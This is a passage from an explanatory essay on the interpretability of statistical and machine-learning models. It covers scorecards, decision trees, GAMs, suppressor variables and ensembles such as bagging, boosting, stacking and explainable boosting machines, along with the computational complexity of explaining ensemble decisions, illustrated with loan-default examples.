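Twenty years later, Hooker and Mentch argued that Breiman's division was arbitrary. In their view, he kept confusing data models with parametric models, which fix a formula in advance. The equation y = f(x) + noise is also a data model, even when the form of f is left open, and a random forest can estimate f. Statisticians have since worked out how much the predictions of certain forests would vary from sample to sample. An analyst can therefore attach a standard error to a prediction from hundreds of trees, though the theory doesn't always guarantee that the prediction is centred on the true value. *Exploration, inference and prediction in neuroscience and biomedicine* (2019) places inference, which is about single parameters, and prediction, which is about the accuracy of the whole model, at opposite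 ends of a continuum.

The remaining difference between data modellers and algorithmic modellers seems to be the questions they ask, which explains why the white-box models in use today fit neither camp. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that the clash left no room for models fitted purely for prediction but kept small enough to read. Data modellers would object that such a model describes no mechanism, and algorithmic modellers had no reason to keep it small.

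### From scorecards and CART to optimised models

According to Hoadley, Fair, Isaac's engineers developed what amounted to generalized additive models in the 1960s and 1970s. A scorecard cuts each characteristic, such as the number of recent late payments, into intervals and gives each interval its own points, so each fitted curve is a step function. In Hoadley's simplified example, the raw inputs are 12 monthly bills and 12 monthly payments. The engineers derived hundreds of characteristics from them, kept about 100, cut each into about 10 intervals, and made separate scorecards for about 10 groups of customers, which gives around 10,000 possible weights. They also imposed rules, for instance that certain signs of late payment could only lower the score. They judged the models by their performance on a test sample and did not test the weights for statistical significance.

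Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs under that name in 1986. They fit the curves one at a time, using a procedure called backfitting. In a model that predicts the size of a loss, for example, the program estimates the late-payment curve by subtracting the other features' current contributions from the outcome and smoothing what is left against late payments. It then moves to the next feature, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Explainable boosting machines, a recent kind of GAM, build their curves from many small trees instead.

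Classification trees have a similar history. Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published CART (classification and regression trees) in 1984. CART chooses the question that best separates the outcomes in the training data, splits the data accordingly, and repeats this within each part. It then prunes branches that contribute too little. It does not check whether a different first question would have produced a better tree overall.

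CART can perform badly even when a perfect tree exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two yes–no features is "yes", and each feature is a fair coin flip. A tree that splits on both features would predict the outcome perfectly. But neither feature alone helps predict it, so nothing favors splitting on either first, and CART may choose an irrelevant feature that looks useful by chance.

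Rudin points out that Breiman wrote about "trees" when he meant CART trees, and that nobody could have done much better on a computer from 1984. With 100 yes–no features, there are about 90 trillion ways to fill in a tree with three questions on each path. CART builds one by evaluating fewer than 700 candidate questions. Testing every tree at a million per second would take nearly three years, so faster hardware alone would not have been enough. Newer programs minimise the error plus a penalty for each end point, and rule out whole groups of trees by proving that none can beat the best found so far. Rudin reports that they find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list all the good ones. Other programs optimise sparse GAMs and short scorecards.

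Computing power therefore changed which white-box models people could find more than it changed the models themselves. Given a seven-question tree, a lender in 1984 could have used it as easily as a lender today. Rudin also thinks Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict because he compared forests only with linear models and CART trees.

### A correct weight on an irrelevant feature

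A better search doesn't settle what the finished model reveals about the world. Consider an example that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take from earlier work by Stefan Haufe and others. The outcome is y = z. The two features are x1 = z + d and x2 = d, where d is a disturbance that is independent of z. Since x1 − x2 = z + d − d = z, the model

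y = x1 − x2

is exactly right every time. It gives x2 a weight of −1, although x2 is only d and so has no correlation with y.

Suppose z and d are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then x1 is 2, 0 or −2. Half the time it is 0, and y could be either +1 or −1 unless we also know x2. The two features together determine y. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that anyone who read the weights as importance would conclude that x1 and x2 contribute equally.

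Weighing flour in a bowl works the same way. The bowl's weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, but you need to subtract it from the reading on the scale. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model may need age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. The model will then give age a weight, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk.

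The weight of −1 is correct, but it only describes cases with the same x1. Among those, a higher x2 goes with a lower y, just as a heavier bowl means less flour when the scale shows the same total. The effect of a change also depends on whether you change the model's input or the bowl itself. If you only enter a higher bowl weight, the predicted amount of flour falls, while the real amount stays the same. If you use a heavier bowl, the scale reading rises too, so the prediction doesn't change.

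Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a model unambiguously, however simple it is, without knowing how its training data arose. In their view, this undermines the usual claim for white-box models, including GAMs. In their example, a hiring model has a weight on sex or race. An auditor who sees only the formula can't tell whether the weight means that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from some other feature.

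An auditor who also has data can compute the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the example, this is positive for x1 and zero for x2, so the suppressor x2 no longer counts as important. The auditor needs the data because the covariances aren't in the model's formula. Whether covariance is the right measure depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the outcome, and argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. That rule is sensible for a scientist looking for risk factors, but an engineer deciding which sensors to keep would be wrong to follow it, because without x2 the model fails in half the cases where it needs to be certain.

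### Correlated features

Suppressors are a special case of a more common problem with correlated inputs. Suppose the lender records late payments over the past 12 months and over the past 24, and the two counts nearly always agree. A formula with weights of 0.4 and 0.4 then makes almost the same predictions as one with weights of 1.3 and −0.5, although the negative weight in the second seems to reward applicants for late payments.

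In a linear regression with two features on the same scale and correlation r, the variance of the estimated sum of the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + r), and the variance of their estimated difference is proportional to 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.99, the standard error of the difference is about 14 times that of the sum. Training can therefore determine the total effect quite precisely while leaving its division between the two features highly uncertain.

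*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the fitted weights of linear models with many features. One of its datasets has 21,263 superconducting materials and 81 features, most of them different averages and spreads of the same eight physical quantities. Another has 40,000 simulated particles in a glass-forming liquid, with six quantities each averaged over ten distances. The weights changed a good deal from one training sample to another and swung between positive and negative across features with nearly the same physical meaning. This can happen even when a model predicts new data well.

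Ridge regression is a common remedy. It penalises large squared weights, so it favours 0.4 and 0.4 over 1.3 and −0.5. Sharma and colleagues found that it reduces the swings in the weights but that caution is still needed. The pattern of weights can vary a lot with the strength of the penalty while accuracy hardly changes. Analysts usually choose the strength that predicts best, so they have little reason to prefer one pattern to another.

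### Reading causes into a formula

Even a stable weight on a relevant feature may not reflect a cause. *Everything Is Prediction* distinguishes between p(y | x), the probability of an outcome among people who have the feature value x, and p(y | do(x)), the probability if someone sets the feature to x. A predictive model estimates the first, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires the second, which can't be derived from even a very accurate predictive model without further assumptions. For example, a feature may predict an outcome well because the outcome causes it.

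The loan formula predicts a lower risk for an applicant who lowers their debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.25, but the real risk may be no lower if they did so with an unrecorded loan from a brother. Rudin accepts that interpretability and causality are separate, and gives the example of reoffending, where past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. For causal questions, Rudin prefers methods such as comparing people who are nearly identical except for the feature of interest, rather than interpreting a single fitted model.

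People easily interpret a model's results as causal, perhaps most easily when the model is clear. In the late 1970s Breiman presented a decision tree about delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges. One split separated cases in District N, where delays were longer, from the rest. As he left, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there "were dragging their feet". Breiman told the story to show how readable trees are, but the tree alone couldn't show whether the delays came from slow judges, a shortage of courtrooms or harder cases.

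The judge understood the tree but was wrong about what it described. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) finds the same error in business research, where researchers take valid statements about how a model's predictions vary with its features and reword them as statements about real outcomes. The original statements are still true, and for some purposes they are what people need. If a lender's formula gives a suppressor a weight of −1, raising that entry by one lowers the score by one. A rejected applicant can learn the reason for the decision from the formula, whether or not the entry is related to default.

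## Which combinations of models stay readable

A lender can train several models and combine their outputs, and the combination often predicts better than any single model in it. Whether a person can still read the combined model depends on its form. The average of two linear regressions is another linear regression, so anyone who can read the original two can read it. The average of 100 decision trees can also be written as one decision tree, but that tree usually has far more branches than a person could follow. A useful test is therefore whether the combined model is the same type as its parts and still small enough to read.

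### How bagging, boosting and stacking work

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains the same kind of model on many random versions of the data, called bootstrap samples. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1994) trains 50 decision trees, each on a different sample that leaves out about 37% of the training rows. The final prediction for a new case is the category that the most trees predict, or the average of their predictions if the outcome is a quantity.

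Averaging reduces error because the models' mistakes partly cancel. Suppose two models predict losses of €8,000 and €14,000 on a loan that actually loses €10,000. In thousands of euros, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average prediction is 11, with a squared error of only 1. The difference of 9 is the variance of the two predictions around their own average. For any set of models, the squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error minus the variance of the predictions, so averaging helps only as much as the models disagree.

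Trees trained on different samples often disagree, because a few different rows can change the first question and everything below it. On simulated data where the lowest attainable error was 14.0%, Breiman's single trees misclassified 29.0% of cases and his bagged trees 19.4%. Nearest-neighbour predictions hardly vary between samples, and bagging left their error unchanged. Breiman's largest reported improvement, from 10.0% to 5.3% error on heart attack patients, deserves less weight because copies of the same patient's record probably landed in both the training set and the test set. To balance the outcomes, he had included nine copies of the record of each patient who died, apparently before splitting the data at random.

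Combining models by majority vote can raise or lower accuracy. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

In practice, models' errors are correlated. If each tree's prediction has variance v and any two predictions have correlation r, the average of M trees has variance rv + (1 − r)v/M. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, which is probably why Breiman's error stopped falling at about 25 trees. In a random forest, the random choice of features at each split also lowers r.

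As an example of boosting, suppose four borrowers with zero, one, two and three late payments caused losses of 0, 0, 4 and 8 (in thousands of euros). The starting prediction is the average, 3, which leaves errors of −3, −3, 1 and 5. The best tree with a single question asks whether a borrower has more than one late payment, and predicts errors of 3 for those who do and −3 for the others. Adding half of this output changes the predictions to 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The next tree, fitted to the remaining errors, separates borrowers with more than two late payments from the rest. Adding half its output changes the predictions to about 0.92, 0.92, 3.92 and 6.25.

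For yes–no outcomes, the best-known early boosting method instead gave more weight to cases that the previous trees had misclassified. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, showed that this approximately fits a sum of trees on the log-odds scale. Boosting can also correct for trees that are all too simple in the same way, which averaging can't. In one of their simulations, bagging did very poorly with one-question trees, presumably for this reason, while boosting did well.

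Stacking usually combines different kinds of model and learns how to weight them. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the training rows into several parts, such as ten.
2. For each part, train every base model on the other nine and record its predictions for the part left out.
3. Train the meta-model to predict the true outcomes from the recorded predictions.
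4. Retrain every base model on all the rows.

A new case goes through the retrained base models, and their outputs go into the meta-model.

Step 2 produces what are called out-of-fold predictions, meaning that each comes from a model that was not trained on the row it predicts. A nearest-neighbour model makes no mistakes on its own training rows, since each row is most similar to itself. If the meta-model learned from those predictions, it would rely on the nearest-neighbour model entirely, however badly that model did on new cases. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023) note the same effect in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*: when the weights for a series of ever larger regressions are fitted to the training data, the largest regression gets all the weight.

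A linear meta-model could put all its weight on the best base model, so with enough data it should do at least about as well as that model. It can do better when the base models make different mistakes. On nine of ten datasets, Ting and Witten's linear meta-model beat the base model with the best cross-validation score, and it tied on the other.

### Combinations that collapse into one readable model

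Take two linear regressions for the size of a loss:

loss = 1 + 2 × late payments + 4 × debt ratio

loss = 3 + 1 × late payments + 8 × debt ratio

Their average is 2 + 1.5 × late payments + 6 × debt ratio. An average of a thousand such regressions would also have one constant and two weights, so the lender could keep only the average. The same is true of GAMs if their contributions add up on the same scale, because the average of several late-payment curves is one late-payment curve.

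An average of linear models is still linear, but it can use more features than any one of them. Breiman also bagged linear regressions that each used only some of 30 available features. The features selected vary with the sample, so an average of 50 five-feature formulas may contain all 30. That average would be too long for a lender who wanted a five-feature formula.

Sometimes a combination is no larger than a single model. Suppose an analyst grows a large tree and prunes it back step by step, so that each tree in the series contains the next. A weighted sum of these trees has the same branches as the largest tree given a nonzero weight, and only the numbers at its end points change. Chen and colleagues propose a way to stack such a series that never uses a larger tree than the one a standard selection rule would pick. They prove that the combination has a strictly lower expected error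 than that single tree, assuming that the analyst knows the noise level and chooses the branches on separate data, and that successive models differ by at least three parameters. The combination is also no harder to read than the single tree, so it avoids the loss of interpretability that Chen and colleagues mention as a common worry about combining models.

Boosting with one-question trees is more widely useful. Each tree depends on one feature, so the trees that split on late payments add up to a function of late payments alone, and those that split on the debt ratio add up to a function of the debt ratio alone. A sum of any number of one-question trees is therefore a GAM, as Friedman and colleagues point out. In the boosting example, the starting value and the two trees form a curve with three steps, which equals 0.92 for up to one late payment, 3.92 for two, and 6.25 for three or more.

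Boosting is additive because it adds up base models, but the result is not necessarily additive in the features, as the statistician Hothorn and a co-author explain. Boosted trees are additive in both senses only if each tree uses a single feature.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a boosted ensemble whose trees collapse in this way. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine*, from the documentation of the InterpretML software package, the program boosts one feature at a time. It fits a small tree to the current errors using only late payments, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, does the same with the debt ratio, and cycles through the features many times. Because each step is small, the order of the features hardly matters. A tree may have several questions as long as they all concern the same feature. WVView's *Interpretable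 Machine Learning with Explainable Boosting Machine* puts the number of boosting iterations in the thousands.

After training, the program can replace the individual trees with one curve per feature by adding up the trees' outputs at each value of that feature. Suppose a lender's model has ten features and trains for 5,000 rounds on each of 16 random samples of the data (16 is the current default in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*). The resulting 800,000 trees reduce to ten curves, and a prediction is a constant plus one number read from each curve. The reader will probably want a plot, because a curve can have up to about a thousand steps by default.

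The default training procedure stopped following a strict rotation in February 2024. According to InterpretML, the new procedure can change the curves, although it may also improve accuracy. The model is a sum of curves under either procedure, but the shape of those curves can depend on how the model was trained.

An auditor can test whether a model is a GAM using only its outputs. The auditor compares two applicants who differ only in late payments and subtracts one log-odds output from the other. In a GAM that adds on the log-odds scale, the contributions of all other features cancel, so the difference is the same whatever debt ratio the applicants share. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) uses such differences to draw the curves of any GAM. If the differences change with the debt ratio, the model is not a GAM on that scale.

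Many EBMs would fail this test, because by default the program also adds some pairs of features. According to slides by the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2020), the program first fits the single-feature curves and freezes them. It then ranks the possible pairs by how well they match the remaining errors and boosts as many as the user wants. Each pair contributes a surface rather than a curve, and a reader can view that surface as a heat map.

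*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of adding terms for pairs of features. A prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, because a pair's contribution belongs to both of its features, and no single plot shows the whole effect of a feature. In the paper's bicycle rental example, a reader needs one curve and seven surfaces to work out the effect of the hour. The paper proposes keeping one plot per feature but allowing several curves on it, such as one for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off.

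Pairs of features also make the plots ambiguous. A programmer could move part of the debt ratio's effect from its own curve to a surface for debt ratio and late payments without changing any prediction. Chang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by moving as much of each effect as possible into the single-feature curves.

### Combinations that lose the form

Larger trees introduce interactions between features. If a tree uses the debt ratio only for borrowers with more than one late payment, no single curve can represent the debt ratio's effect. An end point reached after k questions depends on at most k features, so a sum of trees of depth k contains interactions among up to k features, no matter how many trees there are. Friedman and colleagues state the limit in terms of end points, writing that a tree with m end points allows interactions among up to m − 1 features, if there are that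 many. A tree with eight end points reaches seven only if its questions form a single chain. If the tree is balanced, its depth is three, so it allows interactions among at most three features.

The extra depth is worth having only if the features interact. In a simulation without interactions, Friedman and colleagues' boosted one-question trees had an error of 5.4%, against 7.2% for trees with eight end points. In another, where six features interacted in pairs, the error of one-question trees never fell below 35%, while trees with four end points reached 13.4%.

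Writing such an ensemble as a single tree shows how complicated it can get. Attaching a copy of one tree with eight end points to every end point of another such tree gives a tree with 64, and combining 100 of them this way gives one with 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these end points are empty because they require contradictory answers, such as more than three late payments and fewer than two. The 100 trees contain 700 questions. If these are spread evenly over ten numerical features, they cut each feature into at most 71 intervals, which leaves at most 71^10, or about 3 × 10^18, distinct regions.

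An ensemble with counts as large as these can still be readable if the reader can look up each feature's contribution separately. A hundred one-question trees have 2^100 combinations of end points, or about 10^30, but they reduce to one curve per feature. Similarly, a model with ten features and up to four curves for each, as in the 2026 paper's proposal, can combine them into about a million formulas, but a reader has at most 40 curves to study. By contrast, boosted trees of depth three with ten features may need 10 curves, 45 surfaces for pairs, and 120 three-way terms that nobody can draw on a flat page.

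Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, calls boosted trees "interpretable procedures" and offers tools for interpreting them. The claim seems to depend on those tools. If so, the trees can be explained after the fact, but a reader still couldn't follow a prediction through them.

A combination can lose its form even when all the base models are logistic regressions. Suppose two lenders' models give these log-odds of default:

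−2 + 2 × late payments + 2 × debt ratio

−2 + 0.5 × late payments + 6 × debt ratio

Averaging the log-odds gives −2 + 1.25 × late payments + 4 × debt ratio, which is another logistic regression. Averaging the probabilities makes the effect of a late payment depend on the debt ratio and on how many late payments the applicant already has. For an applicant with no debts, the first late payment raises the log-odds of the averaged probability by 1.34 and the second by 0.96. At a debt ratio of 0.5, the increases are 1.23 and 1.17. This average is therefore neither a logistic regression nor a GAM on the log-odds scale. Averaging the log-odds keeps the result readable, but the two averages give different predictions, and a lender would need test data to find out which is more accurate.

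Voting can do more damage. Take three linear rules, x > 0, y > 0 and x + y < 0, and let the majority decide. At x = 1:

| y | x > 0 | y > 0 | x + y < 0 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| −0.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |

As y rises, the decision changes from yes to no and back to yes. A single linear rule can't do this, because its answer changes at most once along any straight line. If the three rules' scores, x, y and −(x + y), were added directly, the sum would be zero everywhere, which is still linear. Turning each score into a yes or no before combining them removes the linear form.

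This majority happens to equal a short rule, 1/x + 1/y > 0, wherever x and y are both nonzero. The left side is a sum of one curve per feature. But hardly anyone would guess this from the three original rules, and there is no reason to expect such a formula for 50 rules with 20 features. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that some standard explanations are computationally intractable even for ensembles of two linear models.

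### When one model feeds another

Instead of combining models side by side, a bank can chain them. Suppose it first calculates a strain score and then uses it to predict default:

strain = 0.5 × late payments + 2 × debt ratio

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.3 × late payments + strain

Substituting the first formula into the second gives −3 + 0.8 × late payments + 2 × debt ratio, which is the original loan formula. If the bank instead passes on only a flag, which is 1 when the strain is above 1 and 0 otherwise, the formulas don't merge into a single weighted sum. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3, the first late payment raises the strain from 0.6 to 1.1 and adds 1.3 to the log-odds. For an applicant with no debts, the first late payment adds only 0.3.

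This pipeline is still easy to follow, because the flag has a clear meaning and a reader can check the two steps in turn. Fair, Isaac's scorecards worked similarly. The customer's group determined which scorecard applied, and a reader needed only that one. So a combination can be readable even when it belongs to a different class of model than its parts, as long as it is small and its intermediate results are meaningful.

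Chaining models also keeps the result readable if every step uses the same single feature. Chang and colleagues build layers of trees in which later trees take earlier trees' outputs as inputs, but they connect two trees only if both use the same feature. The output of each chain therefore depends only on that feature.

Neural networks are long chains of this kind. A layer without its curve multiplies the inputs x by a table of weights W1. Adding a second such layer with weights W2 gives W2(W1x) = (W2W1)x, where W2W1 is another table of weights. A hundred linear layers could therefore be merged into one, so depth alone does not destroy the linear form. A curve such as σ between the layers prevents this merging, even in a network with a single hidden layer.

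A model can also contain curves and stay readable, as a GAM does. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes neural additive models, which give each feature its own neural network and add up the outputs. The network for late payments may have many layers, but a lender can plot its output against the number of late payments and ignore what happens inside.

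Models become harder to read in combination when they add features together and then apply a nonlinear function to the sum. A hidden unit applies σ to a weighted sum of late payments and debt ratio, the rule x + y < 0 turns a sum into a yes or no, and a logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. Each is readable on its own because it has only one nonlinear step, which a reader can undo to get back to the sum. Once several sums that were transformed differently are added together, there is usually no way to undo all the transformations at once.

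### Stacking scores that have no meaning of their own

A stack is also a pipeline, and it can stay readable if the base models and the meta-model are all linear regressions, because the whole stack is then one linear regression. But people usually stack models because they are of different kinds, and then the formulas don't merge. The meta-model's inputs are scores, such as 0.31 from the boosted trees, which describe a model's output rather than the applicant, so the meta-model is hardly decomposable by Lipton's standard.

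Ting and Witten say that one advantage of their linear meta-model is that people can easily interpret it. On a set of 690 credit applications, its weights for one of the two outcomes were 0.63 for a decision tree, 0.30 for a naive Bayes model, which treats the features as independent within each class, and 0.04 for nearest neighbours. These weights can help an engineer decide whether the nearest-neighbour model is worth keeping, but they don't help an applicant, because none of them refers to anything in the application.

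Even the engineer should be careful when interpreting the weights. The base models all predict the same outcome, so their outputs are highly correlated, as Chen and colleagues note. As with the two counts of late payments, the data then determine the models' total weight much better than how that weight is divided among them. On an artificial dataset with ten classes, Ting and Witten's meta-model gave the decision tree a weight of −0.33 for one class when they allowed negative weights, and 0 when they didn't. The overall error was almost the same, at 31.4% with negative weights allowed and 31.3% without. Better base models may make the problem worse, since accurate predictions of the same outcome have to be similar.

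Stacking helped to win the Netflix Prize, a competition launched in 2006 that offered $1 million for predicting customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. The team that led in 2007 blended 107 sets of predictions, and the merged team that won in 2009 blended hundreds. Many of the base models described films and customers by unnamed numbers learned from the ratings, so the weight given to one of those models did little to explain why a customer might like a film. That probably mattered little for film recommendations, but the complexity also had a practical drawback. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that they had adopted two of the algorithms from 2007, but that the extra accuracy of the later methods they tested did not seem to justify the engineering work.

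Software now builds such stacks automatically. AutoGluon, an open-source program that Amazon's researchers released in 2020, can train boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and other models on tabular data. In its stacking mode, it passes their out-of-fold predictions, along with the original features, to another layer of models and takes a weighted average of that layer's outputs. Ten kinds of model, eight folds and two layers would produce 160 trained models. The final average may have only a few weights, and anyone could check the arithmetic, but an applicant could not learn from those weights how much one late payment affected the result. All 160 models can use the number of late payments directly, and it also influences the upper layer through the lower layer's predictions.

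## How hard it is to compute an explanation of an ensemble

An applicant can't trace a prediction through 160 stacked models, but a computer with access to them might still be able to tell the applicant whether one fewer late payment would have changed the decision, or whether the debt ratio mattered at all. A program can answer such questions almost immediately for some models, but for others every known method may take longer than anyone could wait.

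Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this difference to define interpretability. In their definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering it for the first class belongs to a strictly easier complexity class than answering it for the second. With this definition, one could try to prove mathematically that ensembles are less interpretable than their parts. Barceló and colleagues wanted to know whether a formal definition would agree with common opinion, for instance that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, and on most of their questions it did. They don't claim that their definition is the right one.

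### Questions about a single decision

The definitions apply to classifiers, which output yes or no. The loan formula becomes a classifier if the lender refuses everyone whose probability of default is above 0.30 (log-odds above about −0.85).

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. Someone with three late payments has log-odds of at least −0.6 even without any debt, so three late payments are a sufficient reason for refusal. Two late payments are not sufficient, because an applicant with no debt would then have log-odds of −1.4 and get the loan. For the applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5, only the two values together are sufficient. A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that no real person has, so it can include more features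 than a reader needs in practice.

The smallest change is the smallest number of features that would have to differ to reverse the decision. Here that number is one, since either a single late payment or a debt ratio of 0.27 would have been enough. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for CK. However, this definition ignores effort, so lowering the debt ratio to 0.27 counts the same as paying off every debt.

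A related question asks what share of the possible values of the other features would leave the decision as it is.

The Shapley value divides the output among the features. For feature i out of n, it is

φi = the sum, over all sets S of features without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the expected output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are random. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

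Suppose other applicants have zero or one late payment with equal probability and, independently, a debt ratio of 0.1 or 0.2 with equal probability. Their average log-odds are −2.3, and those of the refused applicant are −0.4. Revealing the refused applicant's two late payments first raises the expected log-odds from −2.3 to −1.1. Revealing the late payments after the debt ratio raises them from −1.6 to −0.4. The increase is 1.2 either way, so late payments account for 1.2 of the 1.9 difference and the debt ratio for the remaining 0.7. In a linear score the order never matters, and each feature's share is its weight times the distance of its value from the average.

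The order does matter for the decision itself. Two late payments with anyone else's debt ratio would lead to approval, and so would a debt ratio of 0.5 with anyone else's late payments. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, whichever value comes second moves the output from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 0.5. Late payments account for 63% of the difference in score but only half of the refusal.

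With 20 features, the formula has more than half a million sets S for each feature, so working through it directly soon becomes impractical.

### Polynomial time, NP and counting

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the input length, n. A problem is in P if some method always solves it in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. For 100 yes–no features, n³ is a million steps, while trying every combination of answers takes about 10^30.

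A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether changing at most three features can reverse a model's decision, because a proposed change can be checked by running the model. Finding such a change may be much harder. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

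A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Checking whether a reason is sufficient is in coNP, since one counterexample shows that it isn't. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which is usually harder than determining whether any exist. Σ2, another class above NP, contains questions such as whether some set of five features determines the decision whatever values the other features take.

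### One model against a vote

Bassan and colleagues applied this scheme to ensembles that decide by a majority or weighted vote, and compared them with single models. Like Barceló and colleagues, they mostly used yes–no features. The table combines their results with earlier ones they cite.

| Question | One tree | One linear classifier | A fixed number of trees | Any number of trees or linear classifiers |
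|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most d features reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-hard | Σ2-complete |
| What share of cases keeps the decision? | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |
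| What is a feature's Shapley value? | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-hard |

The smallest change to an applicant's answers that would reverse the decision is quick to find in a single tree. A program counts how many answers would have to differ to reach each end point with the opposite decision. A tree with 500 end points needs at most 500 counts. In a linear classifier, the program ranks the features by how far each could move the score towards the other decision, then changes them in that order until the score crosses the cut-off.

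Some explanations are hard to compute even for single models. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard for a tree, and counting cases is hard for a linear classifier. Barceló and colleagues therefore found that neither trees nor linear models were easier to explain overall, which fits the earlier comparison of the large tree with the 500-feature formula.

Answering questions about an ensemble can be computationally hard even when its trees are tiny. One such ensemble is built from a list of n conditions on an applicant, each naming three answers, such as "has paid late, rents, and has no savings". It has one tree per condition, which asks at most three questions on any path and votes yes only if all three answers match, plus n − 1 trees that always vote yes. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees is n, so the ensemble predicts yes exactly when at least one condition holds. Deciding whether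 it predicts yes for every possible applicant therefore means deciding whether the list covers every case, which is coNP-complete.

Limiting each tree to one question does remove the difficulty for the first three rows of the table. A tree with a single yes–no question adds one fixed amount to the vote if the answer is yes and another if it is no. A weighted vote of such trees is therefore a single linear classifier, for the same reason that boosted one-question trees form a GAM.

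### Two linear rules that hide a sum

Combining just two linear classifiers is enough to make an explanation hard to compute. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 11. The number of possible selections grows from eight for three numbers to about 10^18 for 60, and the problem is NP-complete.

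Bassan and colleagues turn each number into the weight of a yes-no feature. An applicant's total, s, is the sum of the weights for the questions answered "yes". The first rule votes yes if s is below 11, and the second votes yes if s is above 11. A tie counts as yes, so the ensemble outputs yes for every applicant except those whose total is exactly 11.

An applicant who answers "no" to all three questions has a total of 0 and gets a yes. That decision depends on the answers, because an applicant who answered "yes" to the questions worth 3 and 8 would have a total of 11 and get a no. If the target were 12, no selection of questions would add up to it, and everyone would get a yes whatever they answered. Checking whether the decision depends on the answers therefore means checking whether any selection adds up to the target, so a program that could always check sufficient reasons quickly for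 two linear rules could also solve subset sum quickly. The proof for the smallest change is similar. With a target of 11, the applicant with a total of 0 can reverse the decision by changing two answers but not by changing one.

The difficulty comes from the vote, as it did with the earlier majority of three linear rules. The two rules' scores, 10.5 − s and s − 11.5, add up to −1 for every applicant.

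The result also depends on the weights having many digits. Suppose 60 features are worth up to 100 whole points each, as on a scorecard. The possible totals run from 0 to 6,000, and a program can list the reachable totals by adding one feature at a time. This takes a few hundred thousand steps, even though there are about 10^18 possible selections of features. The same approach works for any fixed number of rules with small whole-number weights, if the program tracks all their totals together. A computer can therefore handle two voting scorecards of ordinary size without much difficulty. Bassan and colleagues report that counting and computing Shapley values similarly become feasible for one linear classifier with small weights but remain hard for large ensembles.

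### A few large trees or many small ones

Most of the questions are tractable when the number of trees is fixed, because a program can go through every combination of end points and discard the contradictory ones. Three trees with eight end points each have 512 combinations, but ten such trees have about a billion. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is an exception, because it is NP-complete even for one tree.

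Bassan and colleagues conclude that practitioners who care about interpretability should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, and should be wary of adding linear classifiers to the ensemble. This is reasonable advice for someone writing a program to compute explanations, but it may be bad advice for a person reading the model. Most readers couldn't follow three trees with 1,000 end points each, whereas a lender can plot the sum of 100 one-question trees as a few curves.

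In this scheme, explaining an ensemble of neural networks is no harder than explaining a single network, because placing the networks side by side and adding a layer that takes the vote gives one larger network. The problem is still hard, since checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete even for one network.

### Why Shapley values for boosted trees are fast

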